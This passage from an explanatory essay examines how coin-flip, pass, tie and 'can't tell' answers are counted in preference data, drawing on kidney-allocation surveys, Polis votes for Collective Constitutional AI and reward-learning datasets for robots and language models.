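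If the coin group had voted like the forced group, about 71% of its coin votes would have gone to the majority patients. Those patients would have received 83.4% of the group's 930 votes, or 776. They received 581, so the other 195 would have had to come from the 275 coin votes.

This calculation assumes that the two groups differed only in whether they could flip a coin. It also assumes that people who took a side when they had that option would have taken the same side without it. The second assumption is doubtful, since almost everyone in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment with gambles reversed at least one preference when the neutral answers were removed. Some of the extra votes for majority patients may therefore come from people who switched sides.

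A conference poster by McElfresh and colleagues sums up the result as "indecision ≠ indifference". This is right if indifference means that two patients have exactly the same value, but the result doesn't rule out that people flip a coin when the patients are close in value. Someone with a faint preference for one patient might choose the coin when it is available and that patient when it isn't. A group of such people would lean towards the majority patient, as the participants did.

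### One extra drink

The 71% is an average over 15 very different questions. The same calculation for single questions gives results from about 30% to 97%.

| Question | Majority, minority, coin | Forced vote | Implied share of coin voters leaning to the majority patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22, 5, 35 | 54 to 6 | 97% |
| 13 | 29, 4, 29 | 55 to 5 | 96% |
| 9 | 29, 8, 25 | 43 to 17 | 62% |
| 1 | 31, 5, 26 | 38 to 22 | 32% |

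(The published table lists only 2 coin votes for question 1, but the group's size and the total number of coin votes both require 26.)

With about 60 people in each group, the low figure for question 1 could easily be chance, but the high figures for questions 10 and 13 are much harder to explain by chance. If the 35 people who chose the coin on question 10 had no preference, the forced vote should have been about 38 to 22, but it was 54 to 6. A developer correcting for a missing neutral option therefore couldn't just assign 71% of the undecided votes to whichever side was ahead.

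McElfresh and colleagues describe a case that fits the pattern of question 10. Two patients are identical except that A has three drinks a week and B has four. (The survey counted drinks per day.) When participants had to choose, they "would overwhelmingly give the kidney to patient A", but when they could flip a coin, most preferred to do so. The researchers suggest that forced choice is arguably biased against B and other people who drink more than average.

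Half-vote coding would not remove this bias. Suppose a developer fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the answers to question 10. The majority patient's score is higher by 2.20 with forced choice, 1.48 with coin votes dropped, and 0.56 with half-vote coding. If a hospital's software gives the kidney to whichever patient has the higher score, the minority patient loses every time under all three methods. Yet 35 of the 62 people wanted that patient to have an even chance. To respect their answer, the software would have to be able to flip a coin, and the developer would have to record coin votes as votes for a coin flip.

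In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about similar choices between kidney patients. The interviews give some clues about why people would flip a coin over a difference that nearly all of them act on when forced to choose. Several interviewees dismissed small differences, even in features they considered relevant. Three suggested giving little or no weight to features that might be unfair to use, or using them only as tie-breakers.

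A person who thinks this way might consider one drink too trivial to decide who lives, but still use it when nothing else separates the patients. If forced to choose, she would answer perfectly predictably, even though she would rather not base her answer on the drink. Some people may have used gender this way in Bigman and Gray's study.

Other interviewees were unsure for reasons that had little to do with small differences. Six of the 20 lacked confidence in some of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision. Four changed an opinion they had stated earlier in the interview. People like these might also choose to flip a coin if given the option, even though they need more information or time.

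### Five rules for when to flip

McElfresh and colleagues turned five possible reasons for indecision into mathematical models. Each model assumes that a person gives every patient a value and has a threshold, t, that determines when she chooses to flip a coin. She scores the three possible answers and tends to choose the one with the highest score.

In the table below, A and B are the two patients' values, and the gap is the absolute difference between them. The score for choosing B is the score for choosing A with A and B swapped.

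| Model | She flips a coin when | Score for choosing A | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | the values are less than t apart | A − B | t |
| Large difference | the values are more than t apart | A − B | 2 × gap − t |
| Both bad | both values are below t | A | t |
| Both good | both values are above t | A − B | higher value − t |
| No clean win | neither patient is ahead by at least t on every feature | A's lead on A's weakest feature | t |

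The small-difference model is closest to what developers usually assume about ties. The "both bad" and "both good" models come from research on consumers, who may refuse to buy when no product is good enough, or avoid choosing between two very attractive ones because giving either up is painful. The "no clean win" model describes people who are torn because each patient is better in some way. The large-difference model seems odd, since people have little reason to hesitate when one patient is clearly ahead. The researchers say they included it for completeness.

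For an example, take a 30-year-old patient A with no children and a 55-year-old patient B with two. Both have one drink a day. Suppose that a participant values the patients like this:

| | Age | Drinking | Dependents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Patient B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

She slightly prefers A overall, because A's youth counts for a bit more than B's children. If her threshold is 1, the models give these scores:

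| Model | Choose A | Choose B | Coin | Chance of a coin vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 55% |
| Large difference | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 31% |
| Both bad | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 8% |
| Both good | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 77% |
| No clean win | −1 | −1.5 | 1 | 82% |

The last column allows for randomness in people's answers, as the Bradley-Terry formula does, but with three answers instead of two:

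P(coin) = exp(coin score) / [exp(score for A) + exp(score for B) + exp(coin score)]

The same person with the same values and threshold could therefore flip almost never or nearly always, depending on her reason for flipping. The patients in this example are closely matched, both deserving, and each better in different ways, so a developer who sees only her coin vote can't tell which of these led her to flip.

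The paper gives two inconsistent versions of the "both good" model. The scores above come from its appendix and match the stated rule. In the main text, the score for choosing A is A's value, and the score for the coin is twice the lower value minus t. With those scores, a person flips only if both patients are good and fairly close in value.

The five models don't cover every reason for flipping a coin. They all assume that a person can give each patient a score, so none describes someone who can't rank the patients at all, though "no clean win" comes close. In these models, someone who always flips because she refuses to decide who lives would look like someone with a very high threshold who finds every pair of patients too close to call.

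### When undecided people must choose

The models also need a rule for what people do without the coin. McElfresh and colleagues assume that an undecided person does one of two things. With probability q, she thinks again until she settles on a patient, which amounts to ignoring the coin and using only the scores for A and B. Otherwise she picks a patient at random. This gives

P(A when forced) = q × exp(sA) / [exp(sA) + exp(sB)] + (1 − q) × [exp(sA) + ½ exp(sC)] / [exp(sA) + exp(sB) + exp(sC)]

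where sA, sB and sC are the scores for patient A, patient B and the coin. The published equation attaches q to the random pick and 1 − q to thinking again, which contradicts both the written description and a flowchart in the appendix. The version here follows the description. The slip doesn't affect how well the models fit, because the researchers estimated q from the data, and swapping the weights only turns an estimate of 0.3 into one of 0.7.

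The two parts of the formula correspond to two ways of coding neutral answers. If someone always thinks again, her rate of choosing A matches the estimate we get by dropping her coin votes. If she always picks at random, it matches the estimate from half-vote coding, which counts each coin vote as half a vote for each option. For the example pair under the small-difference model, she chooses A 73% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. If she thinks again half the time and picks at random otherwise, she chooses A 67% of the time.

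We can apply the same idea to the totals from the first study. The forced result of 83.4% lies between 77.3% and 88.7% and corresponds to a q of about 0.54. We would expect this result if slightly more than half of the undecided people had thought again and the rest had guessed.

But no value of q produces the result for question 10. The majority patient received 90% of the forced votes, more than both the 64% implied by half-vote coding and the 81% implied by dropping. This could be chance, because only 27 people took a side on that question when they could choose the coin flip. People may also have used a trivial difference between the patients as a tie-breaker. They would then be following a rule that they apply only when forced to choose, which is neither thinking again nor guessing.

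### Which models fitted which people

To test the models, McElfresh and colleagues ran a larger study in which each person judged 40 pairs of randomly generated patients. The patients were 25 to 70 years old, had up to two dependents, and had one to five drinks. After excluding participants who gave a kidney to a patient described as already dead, the researchers had 132 people each in the coin and forced groups. In the coin group, 26 people never flipped. The researchers left them out of the model comparison because they had shown no indecision to explain, leaving 106.

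For each person, the researchers used 20 answers to estimate how much she cared about each feature and where her threshold was. They then checked how well each model predicted her other 20 answers. They also tested a standard preference model, a model that answers at random, and a small neural network. The table shows the number of people for whom each model made the best predictions.

| Best model | Coin group (106) | Forced group (132) |
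|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 |
| Both bad | 8 | 1 |
| Both good | 22 | 1 |
| No clean win | 0 | 2 |
| Standard model | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

(The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether this ranking used the fitted answers or the test answers. It must have been the test answers, because the neural network matched the fitted ones almost perfectly and would otherwise have won far more often.)

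The small-difference model was the most successful of the five in the coin group, but it was best for only about a quarter of the people. This supports the researchers' conclusion that people flip for different reasons. The evidence about any particular person is weaker, because the models predicted almost equally well. For a typical participant, the "both good" model gave the person's actual answers an average probability of about 44%, the small-difference model 43%, and the standard model 41%. Guessing among three answers would give 33%. Over 20 answers, a lead of this size over the standard model makes a person's answers only three or four times as likely, so some people were probably matched to the wrong model.

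The 22 people in the "both good" row are hard to interpret for another reason. If the researchers fitted the version of the model from the main text, these people may have chosen to flip a coin because the patients were closely matched as well as deserving.

People may still have been torn even though "no clean win" failed. Since the features were random, one patient was better than the other on all three in only about 13% of pairs, so a person who demanded a win on every feature would have flipped a coin on nearly all the others. People could be torn in a milder way, for example only when one patient has a large advantage in age and the other has a large advantage in dependents, and no model tests that.

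In the forced group, the small-difference and large-difference models predicted a typical person's answers equally well, even though they make opposite assumptions about when people are undecided. This makes sense because if undecided people always think again, the coin's score drops out of the formula and the two models become identical. We can therefore learn little from forced answers about who would have flipped a coin, or why.

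McElfresh and colleagues also report that these two models did better than the standard one in the forced group, and take this as a sign that they describe people's decisions more accurately. But the two models may have done better because people cared a lot about the features, rather than because people were undecided. Both models count the difference between the patients twice, once in favour of A and once against B, while the standard formula counts it once. Since the researchers limited how much weight each feature could have, the two models could represent preferences twice as strong.

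The estimated preferences were similar whether or not people could flip a coin. Both groups generally favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependents. The coin option seems to have affected when people were willing to act on these preferences more than it affected the preferences themselves.

A developer usually wants one model for many people, so the researchers also fitted the models to groups. When they trained on half of the answers from 100 members of the coin group and predicted the rest of the group's answers, "small difference" was the most accurate of the five models. For a panel of 20 people, "both good" predicted the panel's remaining answers better. With 100 people, the neural network beat all five. A developer with enough data may therefore predict coin votes without a theory of indecision, but wouldn't learn from the network what the votes mean.

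### Language models rarely flip

Dickerson and colleagues later gave 14 of the patient pairs to nine language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The newest date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. Each model judged each pair 60 times and could choose patient A, patient B or a coin flip.

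All nine language models chose to flip a coin far less often than people did, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it the most. Replacing "Flip a coin" with more specific labels, such as "Both patients are too similar", made little difference for most of the language models. These labels correspond to several of the reasons in McElfresh and colleagues' models, so the coin's wording can't be the main reason the language models avoided it.

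Language models normally saw their earlier answers while working through the pairs, as a person would remember theirs, and this probably did affect their choices. When the researchers removed this history, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin in two pairs of patients who differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 did so in one such pair. People are also reluctant to choose in these cases. Having already picked a patient several times may make a language model more likely to keep picking, though the effect was small and most models didn't change.

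Increasing the randomness in the models' answers didn't produce anything like human indecision. Four of the models never chose to flip a coin at either the lowest or the highest randomness setting. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always did at the highest setting, but much of their output there was gibberish, and the researchers had to keep asking until they got a clear decision.

The models were also very uniform when they had to choose a patient. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice on a pair, while for the eight models with reported figures, 0.2% to 6.2% of answers went against the model's own usual choice. It is debatable whether a single model should vary as much as a crowd of people. The models' missing coin flips are a fairer comparison, because individual people were indecisive too. In the larger study by McElfresh and colleagues, 106 of 132 individuals flipped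 at least once.

Confident answers do the most harm where people disagree. Dickerson and colleagues also tested pairs of patients, described by up to five features each, that earlier researchers had chosen because people found them hard. When one patient was better in every way and over 90% of people agreed on the choice, the language models agreed too. On the contested pairs, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. A doctor or patient who asked one of these models for advice would have seen a definite recommendation and no sign that people disagree.

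### Teaching a model when to flip

Dickerson and colleagues then tried to teach language models to decide more like people. They used the 40 answers from each of the 132 people in McElfresh and colleagues' coin group. They fine-tuned (trained further) four open models, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 27B, on each person's first 30 answers, a small set of 3,960 decisions. They tested the models on each person's last 10 answers.

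| Model | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen3 14B | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41% | 56% |

None of the four models had flipped a coin before this training, but a few thousand examples were enough to teach them to do so in a substantial share of cases. However, over 60% of their coin flips came on pairs where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had. The researchers conclude that the models learned to express indecision without learning when it is appropriate.

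Even a perfect model of the group could produce similarly high error rates. The fine-tuned models were given only the two patients, with no information about whose answer they were predicting. Suppose that 30% of people would flip a coin on every pair. A model that flipped 30% of the time would match the group's rate exactly. Yet 70% of its flips would come where the person had chosen a patient, and it would miss 70% of the person's own flips, because nothing in its input identifies who would flip.

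Information about the person seems to help, at least for simple models. In a separate test, Dickerson and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to 20 of each person's answers, and these trees correctly predicted 71% of the same person's other 20 answers. A single tree fitted to everyone's answers had reached 64% on a slightly different split of the data. Language models couldn't use the same information in a prompt. Adding 20 of a person's earlier decisions changed the accuracy of eight models by between −5 and +7 percentage points, and even the best stayed below 55%.

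Testing whether a model flips a coin at the right times requires many people's answers to the same pair of patients. The fine-tuning data lacked these because each person in the coin group saw different patients, but the first study by McElfresh and colleagues had them. A model that had learned this group's indecision would flip a coin in about 56% of its answers to question 10 but only 11% of its answers to question 6, where 55 of the 62 people chose the same patient.

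## Public votes on rules for AI where people may pass

In the kidney studies, people judged particular cases. AI developers have also asked the public to judge general rules, such as that a chatbot should always present both sides of an issue. In the best-known exercise, people voted on possible rules with an online tool called Polis and could pass, or abstain, on any they didn't want to judge. The way Polis counts passes affected which rules the developers used to train a model.

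### From votes to opinion groups

Governments and campaign groups in many countries have used Polis, most famously in Taiwan to decide how to regulate Uber. The organiser writes some opening statements, and participants can add their own. They see the statements one at a time and answer "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". They can stop whenever they like, so most people vote on only some of them.

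Passing is common in Polis consultations. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 of them, with more than 113,000 participants. The median participant passed on 9.5% of statements, and one in ten passed on at least 47%.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how the software turns votes into opinion groups. It first builds a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as 1, passing as 0 and disagreeing as −1. If a participant has not seen a statement, the software fills the gap with the average of other people's votes on it. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

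Next, the software subtracts each column's average and finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most, a method called principal component analysis. This gives everyone a position on a flat map. People who voted on few statements would end up near the centre, so the software moves them outwards. Finally, it divides people into two to five groups based on how close together they are on the map.

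A pass and an unseen statement affect a person's position differently. Suppose 30 people agree with a statement, 5 disagree and 15 pass. If agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0, the average is (30 − 5)/50, or 0.5.

| Response | Value in the matrix | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 1 | 0.5 |
| Not seen | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pass | 0 | −0.5 |
| Disagree | −1 | −1.5 |

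A statement that a person hasn't seen doesn't affect their position on the map, but passing on a popular statement moves them towards the people who disagreed with it. As with the midpoint of a survey scale, this makes sense only for people whose opinion really is halfway between agreeing and disagreeing. Gelauff found that about 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement, so people who often pass could end up near people who often disagree.

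Filling in the unseen votes is also controversial. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), Grossi objects that this attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. The same objection applies to passes if the software treats "unsure" as a middle opinion.

### A pass counts like a disagreement

Polis then looks for statements that every group supports. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees:

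agreement = (number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to 50% when nobody has voted, and they matter less as votes come in. Polis multiplies the groups' results to get a score called group-aware consensus. If 90% of one group and 20% of another agree, the score is 0.18, so a large group can't outvote a small one.

Polis counts a pass as a vote, so passes stay in the denominator and affect the result. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, only mentions the "total number of votes". But Small and colleagues use the same formula to estimate the probability that someone passes, which only works if passes are part of the total. Gelauff also found that the source code includes passes when it calculates agreement to choose which statement to show next.

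Here are three ways to score the statement with 30 agree, 5 disagree and 15 pass:

| Treatment of passes | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as votes (Polis) | 31/52 | 60% |
| Drop them | 31/37 | 84% |
| Count each as half an agreement | 38.5/52 | 74% |

Under the Polis formula, the score would also be 60% if all 15 people who passed had disagreed instead. A pass therefore counts the same as a disagreement in the consensus score, although the map places it halfway between agreeing and disagreeing. The other two treatments correspond to the usual guesses that the 15 would have split like everyone else or split evenly.

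Keeping passes in the denominator prevents a statement that most people pass on from scoring highly. If 5 people agree with an obscure statement and 45 pass, dropping the passes gives 86% agreement, which is even higher than for the statement with 30 supporters. The Polis score is 12%, which is a much better measure of how many people support the statement. But it is a poor measure of how many would object, because 45 disagreements would give the same score as 45 passes. An organiser who wants rules that people can live with, even if they don't support them, should also look at the share who disagree.

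Some people who pass have no opinion, like the hidden "don't knows" in the British survey, though the label "Pass / Unsure" lets them admit this more openly. Others may pass because of how the statement is written or what it is about. Gelauff compared 1,212 statements that organisers had removed with others from the same consultations. The pass rate was 6.7 percentage points higher for the removed statements, but the rate of disagreement was not significantly higher. This suggests that people often pass when a statement is unclear or off topic, although organisers may have removed some statements because so many people passed on them.

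Passes can also reduce the number of people who see a statement. Polis chooses the next statement at random, but some are more likely to appear than others. Gelauff gives the formula for a statement's weight in this draw:

weight = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here a is the agreement score, p is the same score for passes, S is the number of responses, and E measures how well the statement separates people on the map. The last factor favours new statements. If the first five people all pass, a is 1/7 and p is 6/7. If they all disagree, a is again 1/7, but p is only 1/7. With the same E, the statement is then 36 times as likely to appear next as it would be after five passes. Five early passes can therefore bury a statement that later participants might have supported. (Because of a bug, Polis gave all statements the same weight between March 2025 and July 2026.)

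### Rules for training a chatbot

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, used a modified version of Polis to let the public supply principles for a chatbot. Anthropic already used written principles to train models through Constitutional AI, in which a language model does some of the annotators' work by judging which of two responses better fits a principle.

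Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults for *Collective Constitutional AI*, roughly matching the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants saw 21 opening statements, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". They had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all that were available, before adding their own.

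The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. (The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, which seems to be the number per submitted statement.) Huang and colleagues removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275. Polis's method divided the participants into two opinion groups. The researchers then took statements in order of group-aware consensus, starting with the highest, until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing list of principles. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723.

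With two groups, a score of 0.723 requires about 85% agreement in each, and every pass makes this harder to reach. Imagine two statements that each receive 100 votes from both groups, with the same split in each group:

| | Agree | Disagree | Pass | Consensus score | Score without passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Statement 2 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

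Statement 2 becomes a principle and statement 1 doesn't, although nobody objects to statement 1 and 12% of people object to statement 2. Dropping the passes would rank statement 1 above statement 2. Counting passes and dropping them are both defensible, but the choice should depend on whether the developer wants rules with the most support or the fewest opponents.

It is unclear how often this happened. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements people tended to pass on, but they published the votes so that others could. Their measure of polarisation had a median of 0.25, or 0.23 after they multiplied each statement's value by the share of its votes that were not passes. This suggests that passes made up roughly 8% of the votes on a typical statement, though rounding makes the estimate imprecise.

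The researchers made this adjustment because they took passes to show neutrality or indecision, which makes a statement less divisive. A pass therefore lowered the measured conflict over a statement, but it also lowered the measured support used to select principles.

Polis, unlike the Moral Machine, let people who wanted a chatbot to treat different views equally propose this as a rule for others to vote on. The public's principles and Anthropic's shared only about half of their ideas, and impartiality was one of the main differences. One public principle asks for the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible". Supporting this rule is very different from passing, even though both might look neutral.

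Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, age and gender. The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful and Anthropic's slightly more harmless, a barely statistically significant difference.

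On political survey questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this was because it declined to answer more often, probably as a result of the impartiality principles people had voted for.

These results show that the public's principles can produce a capable model, but not how the treatment of passes affected the model, because the researchers did not train another one on the principles that would have won without passes.

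### Ranking replies instead of voting on rules

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI instead asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects. It wanted to see whether their rankings matched its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. OpenAI changed parts of the document in response to the disagreements and rejected or postponed other changes.

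Participants could rank replies as equal, but they apparently could not abstain, since all 18,384 assessments in the published data include a ranking. Someone who couldn't compare two replies had to call them equal or invent an order. In Polis, by contrast, participants can decline to judge a statement, but they can't indicate that two rules are equally good, because they never compare rules.

OpenAI also let participants mark replies as unacceptable before ranking them and collected reasons for the rankings, which helps to explain the ties. For example, on whether people should stop eating beef, one participant ranked two replies joint last, saying both were too confrontational and subjective, so the tie does not mean that the replies were equally good.

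Participants ranked the replies twice, once by their own preferences and once by what would be best for the world. On the beef question, one person personally preferred reply A to reply B but ranked them equal for the world because both left the choice to the individual. The annotator who would take reply A's advice about her mother, but wants a chatbot to treat both views equally, could have expressed both opinions with two rankings but only one with a single comparison.

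The same people rated possible criteria for a good reply, such as citing evidence, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) averaged these ratings to measure how much each criterion mattered to the group. A rating of 0 is neutral, but it affects the result differently from a pass in Polis. Suppose 30 people rate a criterion 5, another 5 people rate it −5, and 15 rate it 0. The average is 2.5. It would be 3.6 without the zeros, but only 1 if those 15 people had chosen −5. Neutral ratings therefore bring the average closer to 0 without counting as opposition. As with half-votes, an average of 0 could reflect either indifference or disagreement.

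Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score new replies and asked 982 people to rank them. The reply with the higher score won slightly more than 60% of the comparisons, but only slightly more than half when the two scores were close, which the researchers call near-ties. The researchers had left out every pair that a participant ranked as equal, so their results can't show whether people consider replies with similar scores equally good or disagree about which is better.

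## How preference datasets record "equal" and "can't tell"

Hitzig and colleagues could leave out the pairs that people ranked as equal only because OpenAI had let people record ties. Many preference datasets don't record ties. Developers who do collect neutral answers handle them in different ways before training, and one of the oldest methods is also one of the most careful.

### "Tie" and "can't tell"

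In their 2017 experiments with simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues counted a tie between two clips as half a vote for each and deleted the pairs that contractors couldn't compare. They told contractors to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand what was going on or found it hard to evaluate.

The task of keeping a pendulum upright shows why the difference matters. The instructions told contractors to expect many ties, because the pendulum would often have fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells", because it would often be off the side of the screen. Two fallen pendulums are equally bad, so they should get equal scores. But a pendulum that is off the screen may be upright or fallen, and the contractor couldn't see which. The reward model had that information because its input was the robot's measured position and speed instead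 of the video.

Suppose a contractor compares an upright pendulum with a fallen one 100 times. In 60 cases she can see both, and she picks the upright one 57 times. In the other 40, both are off the screen and she clicks "can't tell". If the developer deletes those 40 answers, the upright pendulum wins 95% of the time and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 2.94. If the developer counts them as half-votes, its share falls to 77% and the gap to 1.21. Counting them this way cuts the reward gap by more than half, even though she clicked "can't tell" only because the pendulums were out of the camera's view.

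Deleting the answers also has a drawback, because the reward model still scores behaviour that nobody could judge, and those scores are guesses based on other clips. Someone may also answer "can't tell" when they understand both clips perfectly but find them hard to compare because each is better in some way. Deleting that answer is reasonable too, since a half-vote for each clip would wrongly record the person as indifferent.

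The instructions were also meant to keep both answers rare. Contractors comparing Atari clips were told to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. For several robots, they were given a tie-breaker. With the one-legged hopper, for example, they first checked which one had moved further to the right and, if the two were roughly level, which was higher off the ground. People who must choose without such a rule may invent their own tie-breaker, as the participants in the kidney study seem to have done with one extra drink. With a written rule, the developer at least knows what decided the close cases.

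In some of the experiments, a program that knew the true score replaced the contractors. It declared a tie whenever two clips earned the same reward, which was fairly common in games where points are rare. Christiano and colleagues note that ties still give the reward model a lot of information "as long as they are not too common". We can roughly measure this information in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin flip. If the program always names a winner and either clip is equally likely to win, each answer carries 1 bit. If "A", "B" and "tie" are equally likely, each carries 1.58 bits. But if 90% of the answers are ties, each carries only 0.57 bits on average, because the developer could have guessed most of them.

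### "About equal" as a difference too small to notice

A robot that chooses its own questions can easily ask about pairs that nobody can tell apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot learning how fast its owner would like it to move. Any speed up to 10 metres per second is possible, so the robot tries to rule out half the range with one question by showing her one movement at 4.9 metres per second and another at 5.1.

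A popular method at the time ranked questions by how many possible reward functions the answer was expected to rule out. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question comparing two identical movements gets the highest rank under this method, because the robot can't predict which one the person will pick. Their own method subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's. With identical movements, both are 1 bit, so the question scores zero. A question that splits the possibilities in half, and that every user could answer with confidence, scores 1 bit.

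They also added an "About Equal" answer, based on an older idea from research on consumer choice that people have a smallest difference they can perceive, δ. The formula for choosing A becomes

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − gap))

where the gap is A's score minus B's. The formula for B is the same with the two swapped, and "about equal" gets the remaining probability. When δ is 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. With the value of 1 that the researchers used in most of their simulations, it gives these probabilities:

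| Reward gap | A is better | About equal | B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 2 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

"About equal" suggests that the gap between two options is small, but not necessarily zero. Someone tasting a thousand cups of coffee could honestly call each pair of neighbouring cups equal and still prefer the first cup to the last.

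Bıyık and colleagues tested the "about equal" option with 100 simulated users on four tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. Users who had the option gave fewer wrong answers, and the robot learned their preferences faster. Part of the improvement might have come simply from avoiding wrong answers, so the researchers also compared a robot that learned from the neutral answers with one that discarded them. Learning from them worked better in three of the four tasks and made very little difference in the fourth. The option still helped when each user had a different δ that the robot didn't know.

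These results are a good argument against dropping neutral answers, but only when the people answering resemble the simulated users. Every simulated user had an exact score for each movement and answered according to the formula that the robot assumed. None of them lacked an opinion, tried to save effort or was torn between speed and safety.

The researchers' study with real people used forced choice only. It had 15 participants for the simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm, and after each choice they said whether they could tell the two movements apart. The older method of choosing questions sometimes showed them movements they couldn't tell apart, but they still had to pick one, and the robot learned from that pick as if it were a preference. The newer method largely avoided such questions, and participants found its questions easier.

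Some evidence suggests that real people find the neutral option comfortable to use. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), users rated choices with an "About Equal" option as slightly but consistently easier than placing their preference on a scale. That comparison can't show how much of the ease came from the neutral option, since choosing between two things may be easier than using a scale even without one.

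### Simulated teachers that declare ties or skip

Collecting human judgments for every new algorithm is slow, so robotics researchers often test with simulated teachers. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a standard set of these teachers with human-like flaws. One flips 10% of its answers, another gives the most weight to the end of a clip, and two others give neutral answers.

The "Equal" teacher gives each clip half a vote when their true rewards are close. The "Skip" teacher gives no answer when neither clip earns enough reward, and the developer discards the pair. Both thresholds are 10% of the robot's current average reward per clip. If the robot earns 400 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 20 in a clip of 50 steps. The Equal teacher then declares a tie if two clips are less than 2 points apart, and the Skip teacher skips a pair if neither clip earns 2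 points. Once the robot earns 800 points per episode, both thresholds rise to 4, so the Equal teacher now treats a 3-point difference as a tie.

Lee and colleagues describe skipping as marking two clips "incomparable", as Christiano's contractors could. But their simulated Skip teacher skips a pair when neither clip is good, even though it can compare them. A contractor who saw two fallen pendulums was supposed to call them a tie, while the Skip teacher would discard the pair. If a simulated teacher can both skip pairs and mark ties, the skipping rule applies first, so pairs of equally bad clips are dropped and the only ties left in the data are between better clips. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from unreliable preferences, uses the same definitions of skipping and ties.

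On the hardest walking task, which used a four-legged robot, the Equal and Skip teachers trained better robots than a teacher who always correctly named the better clip. This is probably because that teacher's labels record which clip won but not by how much. The reward model therefore learns from a 0.1-point win as if it were as clear as a 20-point win, whereas a tie label records that the two clips are close.

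Wrong answers did far more damage than neutral ones. Both learning algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested often performed poorly when teachers sometimes chose the wrong clip. If people without a preference guess when they have to choose, a forced choice replaces neutral answers with more harmful wrong ones.

When the researchers chose the pairs of clips that the reward model was least sure about, the Equal teacher declared more ties than when they chose pairs at random, yet the robots learned to walk better. Many ties therefore don't necessarily mean that the questions were wasted. However, the Equal teacher judges close pairs as accurately as any others. The simulated users in the "about equal" experiments made mistakes on close pairs, as people do, and the hardest questions were the least useful for them.

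### What language-model datasets keep

Early datasets for language models handled close calls in different ways. In 2022, OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, ranked several replies to a prompt at once and could mark ties. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data from the same year lists a chosen and a rejected reply for every pair, so a close call looks the same as a clear preference. In 2023, Meta's annotators for Llama 2 had to choose a reply first and then rate how much better it was. Even annotators who gave the weakest rating, "negligibly better / unsure", had therefore already picked one reply over the other.

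More recent datasets record ties explicitly. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 record each judgment as a number, which is negative if the first reply is better, positive if the second is better and 0 for a tie. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains judgments from ordinary and expert annotators, who could call either reply "clearly better" or "slightly better" or declare a tie.

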